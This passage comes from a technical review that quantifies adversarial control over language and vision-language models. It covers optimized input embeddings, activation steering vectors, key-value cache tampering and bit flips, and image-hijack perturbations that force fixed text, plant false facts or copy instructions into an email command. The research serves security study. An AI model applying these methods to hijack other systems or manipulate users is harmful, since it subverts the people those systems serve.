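Five of the models belong to the Pythia family from the research group EleutherAI. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 come from Microsoft, and TinyStories-33M is a very small model trained on simple stories. Fort attacked all eight in the same way, with random contexts and targets, 300 optimization steps per trial and the 50% standard for t_max.

In these runs the attacker could change every position in the context. The only other text in the model's input was the target, which teacher forcing supplied one token at a time.

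| Model | Numbers per embedding (d) | Attack multiplier (κ) | Numbers per output token (d/κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
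| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 | 25.0 |

The stated errors on κ are between 2% and 8%, but the real uncertainty is probably larger. For Pythia-160M, one of Fort's plots gives a κ of 31.2 instead of 36.2, which would raise χ to 25.2. For Pythia-1.4B, a fit to only some of the experiments gives 119 instead of 128.

### Does control grow in proportion to access?

The linear rule predicts that t_max doubles when the attacker controls twice as many positions and halves when there are twice as many simultaneous targets. The table shows t_max for three of the models at different ratios of attacked embeddings to targets. At a ratio of 1/8, eight contexts shared one perturbation of a single embedding, and at a ratio of 8, the attacker had eight embeddings for one target.

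| Embeddings per target (a/n) | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B | Phi-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 16.8 | 22.9 | 4.7 |
| 1/4 | 33.9 | 36.2 | 11.1 |
| 1/2 | 70.6 | 82.2 | 21.3 |
| 1 | 124.2 | 123.7 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 261.7 | 242.7 | 77.3 |
| 4 | 510.5 | 445.1 | 204.5 |
| 8 | 910.2 | 835.1 | not reported |

On Pythia-1.4B, 64 times as much access gave 54 times as much output, which is close to proportional. The same increase gave only 36 times as much output on Pythia-2.8B. On Phi-1, output grew faster than access, with 32 times as much access giving 44 times as much output. One attacked position on Phi-1 controlled 32 tokens, while four positions controlled 51 tokens each. A single κ is therefore a reasonable summary, but it can be off by half at either end of the range.

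Fort also froze a random part of the embedding on Pythia-1.4B, so the attacker could change only a half, a quarter or an eighth of the 2,048 numbers at one position. t_max shrank roughly in proportion. Because the number of positions stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence that control depends on how many numbers the attacker can set.

### Distance between the attack and the output

Real attackers often have other text between their input and the model's answer. To measure the effect of this gap on Pythia-70M, Fort kept the attack at the start of the context and added random tokens after it. κ stayed at about 24 until the gap reached about 100 tokens, then fell by just under four output tokens each time the gap doubled. At 2,000 tokens, nearly the model's whole context window, κ was still about 8.

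Fort optimized new perturbations for each distance, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attack built for one distance still works at another. It also tested only the smallest Pythia model, and its random filler may weaken an attack less than a coherent conversation would.

### How constant is attack resistance?

Fort's abstract describes χ as remarkably stable across model sizes and families, at between about 16 and 25. That range roughly fits the five Pythia models, whose values run from 15 to 25. The three models from other families all have values above 25, including 49 for Phi-1.

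The three models with 2,048 numbers per embedding also have nearly the same vocabularies and sizes, but one embedding controlled 43 tokens in Phi-1, 78 in Phi-1.5 and 128 in Pythia-1.4B. Width does not explain this threefold spread, or why Pythia-2.8B has a lower κ than Pythia-1.4B.

The models look more alike after accounting for width. Across all eight, κ varies by a factor of 5.3 and χ by a factor of 3.3, while the number of parameters varies by a factor of 85. Assuming a χ of 23 and using only a model's width, we can estimate κ to within a factor of about two. The widest of these models has 2,560 numbers per embedding, so applying this estimate to much larger models is a guess.

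Some of the spread could come from the optimizer. Every model got 300 steps at the same learning rate, and a change in the search can help one model much more than another. When Tarasov and colleagues built each vector from 256 learned directions without changing the learning rate, the number of tokens it controlled rose from 335 to 957 on SmolLM2-1.7B, another small open model, but only from 430 to 500 on Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-2.8B's low κ might mean that it resists attack better, or only that the optimizer settings suited it less well.

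The 50% standard and teacher forcing also affect how to interpret κ. If each token at t_max had an independent 50% chance of being right, a model generating freely would write an average of one correct token before its first mistake, although Fort describes the controlled tokens as determined exactly. In one of Tarasov and colleagues' tests on Pythia-1.4B, vectors for 512-token texts scored 99.7% with teacher forcing but reproduced only 44% of the tokens in free generation.

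Exact control is still possible. Fort forced a 40-token poem from one embedding, well below the t_max of 65 for a Pythia model of the same width. Kuratov and colleagues and Tarasov and colleagues later met stricter standards at greater lengths by optimizing for longer. The lenient standard raises κ and the short optimization lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel.

### One embedding against one token

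The table sets the embedding attack on Pythia-70M beside the token attack on the same model.

| | One token | One embedding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input bits the attacker sets | 15.6 | 8,192 | 525 |
| Output tokens controlled (κ) | 0.12 | 24.2 | 202 |
| Output bits controlled | 1.9 | 378 | 202 |
| Input bits per output bit (χ) | 8.3 | 21.7 | 2.6 |

Per position, an embedding gives the attacker control over about 200 times as much output as a token does. But it takes 525 times as many bits to do so, which makes the token 2.6 times as efficient per bit.

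Fort attributes the token's efficiency to training. The model learned to predict text from the embeddings of real tokens, and most of the vectors an attacker can create never appeared in training. Unused precision could also explain the gap. If the model effectively used only about 6 of the 16 bits in each number, the embedding and the token would have the same χ.

Output per position usually matters more to an attacker. An attacker with gradients can set more bits with almost no extra effort, but may be able to reach only a limited number of positions. At these rates, controlling 20 output tokens takes one embedding or about 167 replaced tokens. Efficiency per bit matters when the attacker can change only a few bits, as in a hardware attack on memory. It is also more useful for predicting how control changes with embedding width.

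The figure of 200 comes from one model and a weak token attack. If a better search reached the counting bound of one output token per input token, the embedding's advantage per position would fall to 24-fold, while the token's advantage per bit would grow to about 22-fold. Better optimization would probably raise the embedding figure too, so the ratio could move either way. Embeddings would still have the advantage per position, because a token attack can at best approach a κ of 1 for random targets, and every embedding attack in the table of eight models exceeded 24.

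The two attacks also differed slightly in setup. In the token attack, an unchanged part of a 40-token context separated the attacked tokens from the target, while the main embedding runs had no such gap. A gap would probably have changed the embedding results little, since gaps of up to 100 tokens did not weaken that attack.

### Do later layers give more control?

Fort's method works at any layer, but in all the detailed experiments Fort altered the vectors right after the embedding step. Fort also ran exploratory experiments at later layers but does not report their results.

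An attacker who sets a vector halfway through the model, rather than at the embedding layer, can create activations that no embedding would produce. But attention passes information from earlier positions to later ones at every layer, and this attacker cannot change what it passes in the first half of the model. After the last attention step, changing the vector at one position cannot affect any later position, except through the token the model generates from that vector.

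Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) made the most direct measurements in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, 12 layers and 768 numbers per position. For each target sentence, they optimized one vector that, when added to the activations, made the model write that sentence. The sentences were 5 to 128 words long and came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia.

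The model generated text without teacher forcing. The BLEU score measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the target, and an exact copy scores 100. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. The table gives results for adding the same vector at every position, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

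| Where the vector enters | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 34.0 |
| Layer 0, after attention | 33.3 |
| Layer 0, after feed-forward | 97.7 |
| Layer 3, after attention | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 |
| Layer 10, after feed-forward | 95.2 |
| Layer 11, after attention | 86.0 |
| Layer 11, after feed-forward | 6.3 |
| Just before the output scores | 6.7 |

The collapse at the end happens because a vector added just before the output scores changes each token's score by the same amount at every step. It can make certain words more likely, but it can't make the model write one of them first and another later. A vector added after the last attention step still passes through one feed-forward step, which responds differently depending on what the model has written so far, and that was enough to recover most of the text.

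The low score for embeddings seems to conflict with Fort's results. Subramani and colleagues suspect that embeddings carry only low-level information, but the way they added the vector probably matters too. The vector changed the embedding of every word the model read, including words the model had just written. When they placed one free vector in front of the text as an extra position, it scored 81.7 on the book sentences, and ten such vectors scored 98.7. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was 0.01 in the embedding test and 1 in the tests at individual layers.

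A vector added after attention in layer 6 scored 99.8 even when it was added only at the first position, so in this model one vector in the middle layers did better than one at the input. The test sentences were too easy to show how much better, since every layer from 2 to 9 scored at least 98.6. Random targets would be a harder test, because Subramani and colleagues found that, at layer 6, strings of random tokens were harder to recover than shuffled book sentences, which were harder to recover than intact ones.

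They also limited how many numbers they could choose freely, as Fort did with embeddings. Recovery was perfect with all 768, but BLEU fell to 83.3 with 384 and to 43.4 with 192, and it fell most for longer sentences. These results don't confirm the linear rule, because BLEU is not proportional to the number of tokens controlled, but they show that control depends on the number of free values in the later layers too.

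*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) offers another reason why late changes have little effect. It found that the influence of vectors injected into a model's activations decayed exponentially along the injected direction over the following layers. However, these vectors were not optimized to make the model produce a particular text, and an attacker with access to gradients could look for changes that the model does not dampen.

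The early layers are also where the model reads an optimized input vector. Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to such a vector in Llama-3.1-8B, one layer at a time. Accuracy on the target text fell sharply when they blocked it in the earliest layers but hardly changed when they blocked it in the late layers, even though the vector received the most attention there. An attacker who intervenes after those early layers has to influence the output by another route, which the GPT-2 experiments show is possible at least for ordinary sentences.

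### Control through the key-value cache

A model that generates text stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every position at each layer. The key helps determine how much later positions attend to that position, and the value carries the information they read from it. The model keeps these vectors in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. An attacker who can write to this cache controls what later positions read at every layer.

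The cache contains far more numbers than the embeddings. *CompLLM* (2025) gives the cache's size as positions × layers × embedding width × 2, so in a model with 32 layers, each position has 64 times as many numbers in the cache as in its embedding. Models that share keys and values between attention heads store fewer.

The best attack through the cache must be at least as strong as the best one through embeddings. Every token has an embedding, and every embedding produces keys and values, so an attacker who can freely set the cache entries for a position can copy the effect of any token or embedding there. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks tokens, embeddings and cache entries in the same order and reports that performance on text-generation tasks dropped significantly when researchers optimized only embeddings.

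According to *ReasonCACHE* (2026), the values inserted by such free vectors at each layer mix with those of the real text, and the result shapes the keys and values that the next layer computes. The vectors at one layer therefore also affect all the layers above it.

Research on prompt compression gives some idea of the size of the advantage. *500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024) trained an encoder to compress texts of 96 to 480 tokens into 1, 4 or 16 positions, from which Llama-3-8B had to regenerate the text. When the compressed information was passed as keys and values, the output scored 12 to 27 BLEU points higher than with ICAE, an earlier method that passes it as embeddings.

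When the model answered questions about texts of about 500 tokens, the two methods performed similarly with 16 positions, but the cache version did much better with one. The extra numbers seem to matter most when there are few positions. The scores understate what an attacker could achieve by optimizing for one target, because these encoders produce vectors in a single pass and must work for any text. The two methods also used different signals to start the regeneration, which could explain part of the gap.

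Very small changes to a model's cache can be enough for an attacker with a simple goal. In *CacheTrap* (2025), flipping a single bit in the cache made five open models give outputs the attacker had chosen. Finding the bit required no gradients or weights. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that these were classification tasks, where the attacker needs only a wrong label, not specific text.

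The attacker's choice is also larger than one bit, because the attacker picks which bit to flip. In a 32-layer model with 4,096 16-bit numbers in each value vector, the values at one position contain about 2.1 million bits. Picking one of them is a 21-bit choice, which is easily enough to pick a label. Flips not chosen for their effect are much less useful to an attacker. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) describes tests on cache blocks shared by several requests, in which most flips changed the outputs without making them collapse.

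With broader access, an attacker can replace whole stretches of the cache. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) did this with Qwen 3 models and steered the conversation without changing the visible prompt. The attacker must be able to read and write the cache, which a chat user can't do. The result shows control over the direction of a conversation, which takes far fewer bits than control over its exact wording.

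An attacker can also influence the cache indirectly, through an input whose effects remain there. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) describes images optimized to make a model give a chosen response when a trigger appears later in the conversation. The attack still worked when the model could no longer attend to the image, and cache-swapping experiments showed that the remaining influence came from the entries of later tokens.

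The effect lasted through conversations much longer than those used to build the attack. Some images kept working after a summary replaced the conversation, as long as the system kept the cache entries the model had computed while writing the summary. This is compatible with Fort's distance test, because one stored response needs much less capacity than the long random targets used there. An attacker may be unable to dictate long texts from far away but still be able to trigger a short, fixed one.

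## How many tokens can a single input vector dictate?

Kuratov and colleagues found that one freely optimized vector placed before a text let Llama-3.1-8B predict 1,568 tokens of a book with more than 99% accuracy under teacher forcing. They ran the same test on models of several sizes and families, using both book text and random words.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Book text (tokens) | Random words (tokens) | Share of nominal capacity used |
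|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 9% |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 128 | 116 | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 8% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 128 | 141 | 6% |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 288 | 17% |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 384 | 249 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 28% |

The last column divides the average token gain on book text by the counting bound. The book lengths are approximate because Kuratov and colleagues tested only certain lengths, with none between 1,568 and 2,048 tokens.

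The length of text that one vector can dictate depends on how hard the text is to predict. Each model has a roughly constant information gain, and a text fits into one vector if its total cross-entropy is below that amount. A vector can therefore hold about half as many tokens of random words as of a book. Memorization doesn't explain these results, since one vector also made Llama-3.1-8B output 1,568 tokens of fan fiction published after its training. Tarasov and colleagues found a similar pattern for single tokens, where harder-to-predict tokens tended to need more optimization steps in all four models they checked (rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.59).

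The older Pythia and OPT models use much less of their nominal capacity than newer models of the same width. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better training lets a model use its input vectors more fully. But they optimized the vectors with the same low learning rate for every model. With a higher rate, Tarasov and colleagues got 558 tokens from Pythia-1.4B, more than the 512 in the table for Llama-3.2-1B. Much of the apparent difference between old and new models may therefore come from how the vectors were optimized.

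Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's linear rule predicts. Sixteen vectors determined 7,168 tokens of Llama-3.2-1B's output, 14 times as many as one vector did. For Pythia-160M, 32 vectors determined 2,016 tokens, nearly its full context window of 2,048.

### How well do these results agree with Fort's?

On Pythia-1.4B, Kuratov and colleagues got 139 tokens of random words, close to Fort's 128 random tokens. The match is partly a coincidence. Kuratov and colleagues required 99% accuracy instead of Fort's 50%, which lowered their count, but they also raised it by optimizing for much longer and by using whole words, which are easier targets than random tokens. These differences didn't cancel on Pythia-160M, where Kuratov and colleagues got 65 tokens and Fort got 36.

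In both experiments, Pythia-2.8B gained little or nothing over Pythia-1.4B despite its wider embeddings, so Fort's low κ for the larger model is probably not due only to that experiment's settings.

### Hundreds of tokens in a single pass

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the earlier target tokens as well as the vector. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) removed those earlier tokens. They gave the model no text, only one optimized vector followed by many copies of another, and it had to predict every target token in a single pass.

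Llama-3.1-8B produced 724 tokens of book text or 512 tokens of random words at 99% accuracy when both input vectors were optimized for each text. Mezentsev and Oseledets estimate that, for natural text, a model can recover roughly twice as much information from its input vectors when it writes one token at a time instead of all at once. The two methods were much closer for random words, which makes sense because earlier words are little help in predicting the next one when the text is random.

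A single vector repeated at every position failed even on texts of two tokens, with an average accuracy of 45%. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the model needs a distinct first vector to absorb surplus attention. A simpler explanation is that attention computes a weighted average of value vectors, one from each position, and in Llama models a token's position affects only the weights. If every position holds the same input vector, the average is the same whatever the weights are, so the model makes the same prediction at every position. With a different vector at the start, the predictions can differ because later positions can weight that vector differently.

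A chat system wouldn't normally generate text in a single pass, so this result is better evidence of the vectors' capacity than of a practical attack. An advantage of measuring capacity this way is that an early mistake can't affect later tokens, because the model never reads its own output.

### When 99% accuracy produces almost no text

In ordinary generation, early mistakes spoil the rest of the text. Tarasov and colleagues repeated the 1,568-token experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and then let the model generate freely from the vector. Under teacher forcing, accuracy was 99.1%, with about 15 wrong tokens per text that always included the first two. In free generation, accuracy was 0.4%.

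The opening tokens are probably hard because the model has little or no earlier text to predict them from. They also have little effect on the optimization, since two tokens out of 1,568 barely change the total loss. Tarasov and colleagues tripled the weight of these two tokens in the loss. The first token was then wrong in only 28% of texts, but the second was still wrong in 96%, and free generation recovered 1.5% of the tokens.

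The failure isn't always this complete. In another run at the same length, teacher-forced accuracy averaged 99.96%, while free-generation accuracy averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 49 points, so the model reproduced some texts almost perfectly and others hardly at all. The 1,568 tokens that Kuratov and colleagues report could therefore mean anything from nearly full control to almost none.

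### Growing the target one token at a time

To get exact control, Tarasov and colleagues grew the target one token at a time, starting each search from the previous vector. They stopped when the search failed to reproduce the extended target within 1,000 steps for the new token or 10,000 steps overall. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens of book text with every token correct, with a standard deviation of 380 across texts.

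The main results list free generation from these vectors as 100% accurate, but according to an appendix, the model recovered only about 68% of the tokens with ordinary decoding. The optimizer stops as soon as the correct token has the highest score, even if its lead is tiny. Common software for computing attention adds numbers in an order that depends on the length of the input. The resulting rounding differences can reverse such a narrow lead, and one reversal near the start ruins the rest of the text.

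Tarasov and colleagues recovered most of the lost tokens by generating text with the same fixed-length computation used during optimization. They also found that requiring the correct token to lead by a set margin makes the vector more reliable but shortens the text it can dictate.

| Method on Llama-3.1-8B | Target (tokens) | Correct with teacher forcing | Correct in free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
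| Whole text at once, first run | 1,568 | 99.1% | 0.4% |
| Whole text at once, another run | 1,568 | 99.96% | 40% |
| Token by token, no margin | 1,438 | 100% | 68% |
| Token by token, margin of 2 | 1,251 | 100% | 97% |
| Token by token, margin of 1 and extra weight on narrow leads | 700 | 100% | 100% |

An attacker usually can't choose how the target system does its arithmetic, so 700 tokens is a safer estimate of exact control than 1,438. That is still far more than Fort's κ values of 24 to 128, although those came from much smaller models and random targets.

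The attacker's input may also be some distance from the output. On SmolLM2-1.7B, Tarasov and colleagues inserted 128 to 1,024 tokens of the book's earlier text between the vector and the target. The vector controlled about 350 to 360 tokens at every distance, compared with 335 with no text in between. In Fort's test on the much smaller Pythia-70M, control began to fall once the separation exceeded about 100 tokens.

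### How much of the limit comes from the optimizer?

Changing only the search method can triple the measured capacity. Instead of adjusting the vector e directly, Tarasov and colleagues wrote it as

e = Wz + b,

where z is a short list of numbers, 32 or 256 in the main tests, W is a matrix that turns it into a full-width vector, and b is an offset. They optimized all three together. Because b can take any value, this formula rules out no vector that the direct method could have found. Any gain must come from an easier search.

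On Gemma-3-4B, the count rose from 214 tokens to 697, a slightly larger gain than the near-tripling on SmolLM2-1.7B. Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 1,438 to 1,697. In a smaller test on Gemma-3-4B, a higher learning rate had a similar effect without the new formula, raising the count from 287 to 558 tokens. The low starting counts for some models were therefore due more to the optimizer than to the model.

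Despite these gains, an attacker has to run most of the search again for each new text. When 50 texts on SmolLM2-1.7B shared W and b, each text's z still controlled an average of 742 tokens. But when Tarasov and colleagues froze W and b and optimized only z for 50 new texts, the average fell to 9.

### Depth and width

To test how capacity depends on the model, Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first few layers of several models, briefly retrained what was left, and measured how many tokens of book text one vector could control.

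| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 20 | 39 | 114 | 300 | not reported |
| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | not reported | 1,438 |

A single vector can generally dictate more tokens in a model with more layers. Tarasov and colleagues describe the vector's width as storing the text and the layers as unpacking it. They call the trend monotonic, but a vector controls fewer tokens in the full SmolLM2-1.7B than in its first eight layers alone. The optimizer is a likely cause of this exception, since the improved search reached 957 tokens on the full model.

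Model size has a less consistent effect. The larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one at every depth, but SmolLM2-1.7B outperformed SmolLM3-3B at every depth and Qwen3-8B at two and four layers.

A separate test held depth at eight layers within the SmolLM2 family. At widths of 576, 960 and 2,048, a single vector dictated 42, 85 and 429 tokens. The widest model's vector had 3.6 times as many numbers as the narrowest model's but dictated about ten times as many tokens. The three models came from separate training runs, so width was not the only difference between them.

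Control also grows when the attacker can set a vector at every layer, as in the cache attacks. On the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, this gives the attacker 16 times as many numbers as one input vector. The model then reproduced all 4,096 tokens of a text, about ten times as many as with one input vector. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 8,192 tokens, and the test at the next length ran out of memory.

### Steering without usable meaning

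A vector that makes a model write out a whole chapter may not contain the chapter in a form the model understands. Tarasov and colleagues tested this with HellaSwag, whose questions ask for the most plausible of four continuations. They optimized a vector to make the model reproduce the opening of a question, then placed the vector in front of that same opening. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41% (guessing would give 25%), whereas a vector with the same meaning as the text should have done no harm.

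The effect was more extreme on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which the model had to write its answer. When the vector encoded the question and its worked examples, accuracy fell from 63% to zero, and none of the answers were readable. A random vector lowered accuracy by only half a point, so the drop came from what the optimizer had put into the vector. Some of the drop may be the attack's intended effect, since the optimizer had trained the vector to make the model recite a text rather than answer a question.

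The damage comes from the same early layers that the model needs to reproduce the text. When Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in the first several layers, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal. They conclude that the vector steers the model in a brittle way and doesn't store meaning the model can use elsewhere.

They also tested this by replacing SmolLM2-1.7B's layers with random, untrained ones, keeping only its trained input embeddings and output stage. One vector could still dictate 148 tokens, compared with 335 in the trained model. Exact control therefore doesn't require layers that have learned anything about language.

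The steering is also sensitive to small changes in the vector. Tarasov and colleagues varied each finished vector in two directions and measured the area in which the model still got over 90% of the tokens right. That area shrank about a hundredfold as the target grew from its first tokens to its maximum length. An attacker who cannot set the vector precisely would therefore lose control of the longest texts first.

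Vectors that dictate an exact text may also be able to carry some of its meaning. Bondarenko and Palkin (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, studied the two vectors from the single-pass method. Pulling a vector toward a fixed anchor sharply reduced how accurately the model reproduced the text, but training the vectors to preserve the similarities in meaning among a batch of texts did not sharply reduce accuracy.

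An attacker who wants a fixed string doesn't need the vector to carry meaning, so capacity is a fair measure of control, provided the model reproduces the text in free generation. Capacity is a poor measure for goals that require flexibility, such as making a model pursue a task over a long conversation, because a model given a vector that can dictate 1,000 tokens may be unable to answer a simple question about them.

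### What one vector can do in theory

By the counting bound, one ordinary token from a vocabulary of size V can select at most V different outputs. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that, for any V and N, there is a transformer in which one free vector can select any of the V^N possible texts of N tokens.

Their proof builds the transformer by hand, with one attention layer and a small network after it. The vector has N numbers, one for each output token. If the vocabulary is numbered from 1 to V and the target is Y₁, …, Y_N, the vector is

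s = ((Y₁ − 1)/V, …, (Y_N − 1)/V).

At each step, the model uses its current position to look up the matching number in the vector and converts it back into a token. Each number needs only enough precision to distinguish V values, or log₂ V bits, so this design meets the counting bound exactly.

A second theorem covers outputs that depend on what a user types. With a vocabulary of V tokens, one input token and one output token, there are V^V possible rules for matching responses to inputs. An ordinary token can select at most V of these rules, while a free vector of V numbers can select any of them. If the vocabulary has three tokens, an ordinary token can select at most three rules and a free vector can select any of the 27. Longer responses require more free vectors, and longer user inputs require a deeper model.

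Both theorems show only that such transformers exist, given weights designed for the purpose and a vector that widens with the length of the output or the size of the vocabulary. The hand-built transformer uses one number per output token, while Fort's trained models needed between 15 and 48. Llama-3.1-8B needed about three for book text, but it could predict much of that text on its own.

In a small check on LLaMA-7B, Petrov and colleagues got 24,426 different completions by trying all 32,000 ordinary tokens as the prompt, and at least 46,812 different ten-token outputs by varying a free vector. This confirms that a vector can reach more outputs than a token can, but the outputs found are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^45 possible ones. The experiments with random words are stronger evidence, because success on randomly drawn targets suggests that many similar texts can also be produced.

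The same paper proves a limit on what such a vector can do inside a trained model. Suppose that position i normally gives a share A_ij of its attention to position j, and that the attention layer's output there is t_i. If position i now gives a share a_i to the added vector s, its attention to every other position shrinks by the same factor, to (1 − a_i)A_ij. The new output is

a_i W_V s + (1 − a_i) t_i,

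where W_V is the matrix that determines what attention passes on. The vector can push the output in one fixed direction, by an amount that varies with position, but it can't change which parts of the text get more attention than others. This holds exactly in the first layer. In later layers, the text's own activations have already changed, so the attention among them can change too.

Petrov and colleagues illustrate the limit with a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Ordinary retraining could make it sort in descending order, but optimized vectors could not, even when inserted at every layer. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for networks trained to predict coin flips. Optimized vectors steered even untrained networks effectively, but they could not make a network trained on coins with every possible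 bias predict optimally for a mix of two coins. An attacker who can dictate hundreds of tokens through one vector may therefore still be unable to teach the model a new skill.

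## How much output can an image dictate?

An attacker who controls an image can set hundreds of thousands of pixel values, but in experiments so far, each value controlled far less output than each number in a free embedding. The earliest result that allows this comparison comes from an image classifier with no language model.

### One perturbation for 160 images

In *Multi-attacks* (2023), Fort searched for a single perturbation that would make ResNet-50, a classifier with 1,000 labels, give each of many images its own false label. Fort enlarged small photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, drew a random target label for each, and optimized one perturbation for the whole batch. After 200 steps, the perturbation produced every target label in batches of up to about 160 images.

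A random label out of 1,000 takes almost 10 bits to specify, so 160 labels take about 1,600. The attacker sets 150,528 pixel values, so each value controls about 0.01 bits of output. In Fort's later attacks on language models, each number in an embedding controlled 0.3 to 1.1 bits, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. At 8 bits per pixel value, the attack resistance (χ) is about 750, compared with 15 to 49 for embeddings.

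The true gap could be smaller, because 200 steps is a short search and the test required hitting every target, while Fort's embedding tests required only half. Larger batches produced more successes in total, but probably because the optimizer concentrated on the easier images. The perturbations were also well above the usual 8/255, so an attacker who has to keep the pictures looking normal would control less. A classifier gives only one label per picture, so the attacker can get more output only by adding pictures, and the same perturbation has to work on all of them.

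Fort also varied the number of pixels by adding the perturbation at a lower resolution and then enlarging the result to 224 by 224. More pixels gave more control, but the number of images seemed to grow with the logarithm of the resolution, a pattern Fort judged by eye from a plot. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 multiplies the number of pixel values by 49 but the logarithm of the side length by only 1.6, so the pattern does not fit control growing in proportion to the number of values. This is a weak test, however, because the low-resolution attacks moved some values much further than the high-resolution ones did.

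Two side experiments on 32 by 32 images show that the number of images that can be attacked at once depends on the classifier as well as the number of pixels. The number was higher for a classifier trained on randomly assigned labels than for one trained on the real labels. Averaging the outputs of several classifiers lowered it.

Fort used the results to estimate how finely a classifier divides up the space around an image. If a perturbation can reach N distinct regions around each image and there are C labels, the largest number of images it can control is about

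n_max ≈ log N / log C.

With 160 images and 1,000 labels, N is about 10^480. This applies the counting bound in reverse and suggests that pixel capacity was not the constraint, since 150,528 8-bit values allow about 10^362,000 different images. Fort extended the idea to text in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), the first version of the embedding study. It is the source of the n in the rule t_max = κfa/n.

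### What does a small budget allow?

*Image Hijacks* compared three goals on a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, a vision-language model. The first was to make the model answer any instruction with the same nine-word sentence, word for word. The second was to make it copy the user's instruction into a command that sends an email. The third was to make it answer 20 questions as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

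| Perturbation budget | Fixed sentence | Instruction copied into a command | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The false fact needed a much larger budget than the fixed sentence, even though it isn't longer. It has to change some answers and leave others alone, whereas the fixed sentence is the same whatever the user asks. For the third goal, a 24-word written instruction worked on all 20 questions, which was better than even an unrestricted image did.

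The same experiments tested attackers who control only a square patch of the image but can set its pixels to any value. A patch of 60 by 60 pixels, 7% of the image, forced the fixed sentence 95% of the time, while a patch of 40 by 40 never did. When the patch could appear anywhere in the image, 120 by 120 pixels failed and 160 by 160 succeeded, so not knowing the position raised the required area about sevenfold.

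These results also show that the nominal number of bits an attacker controls is a poor predictor of success. The 60 by 60 patch holds about 86,000 bits, while a budget of 2/255 across the whole image allows about 350,000 but produced no successful attacks. How far the attacker can change each pixel value evidently matters more than the number of bits, presumably because very small changes barely alter the encoder's vectors.

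For comparison, optimizing 32 text tokens with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, with no limit on how strange the text looked, forced the exact sentence only 13.5% of the time. In most of the failures, the model produced the sentence but then kept generating unwanted tokens. *Claudini* showed that token search has improved a great deal since then, so the gap may now be smaller.

### How long can the text be?

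*Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called VMA. In the main test, which used 500 combinations of prompt, image and target text on each of four open models, VMA succeeded in about 90% of cases. A standard optimizer had failed on LLaVA, and VMA differs from it mainly in how it updates the pixels.

GPT-4o judged whether each output met a criterion for the task, which is looser than an exact match. In another of the paper's tests, which tried to replace the user's task with a different one, Phi-3 scored 81% with no perturbation. The paper also used random tokens as targets to stop models from describing paintings. Depending on the model, this protected 78% to 90% of the paintings at 4/255 and 93% to 99% at 16/255. A painting can count as protected even if the model doesn't produce the target tokens, so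 these rates are weak evidence of exact control.

*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard, requiring the model's freely generated output to match the target character for character. The five targets were one to 17 words long, and the perturbation budget was 16/255. On the question used for optimization, VMA's success rate ranged from 31% to 99% across four models and two sets of images, while a new attack's ranged from 88% to 99%.

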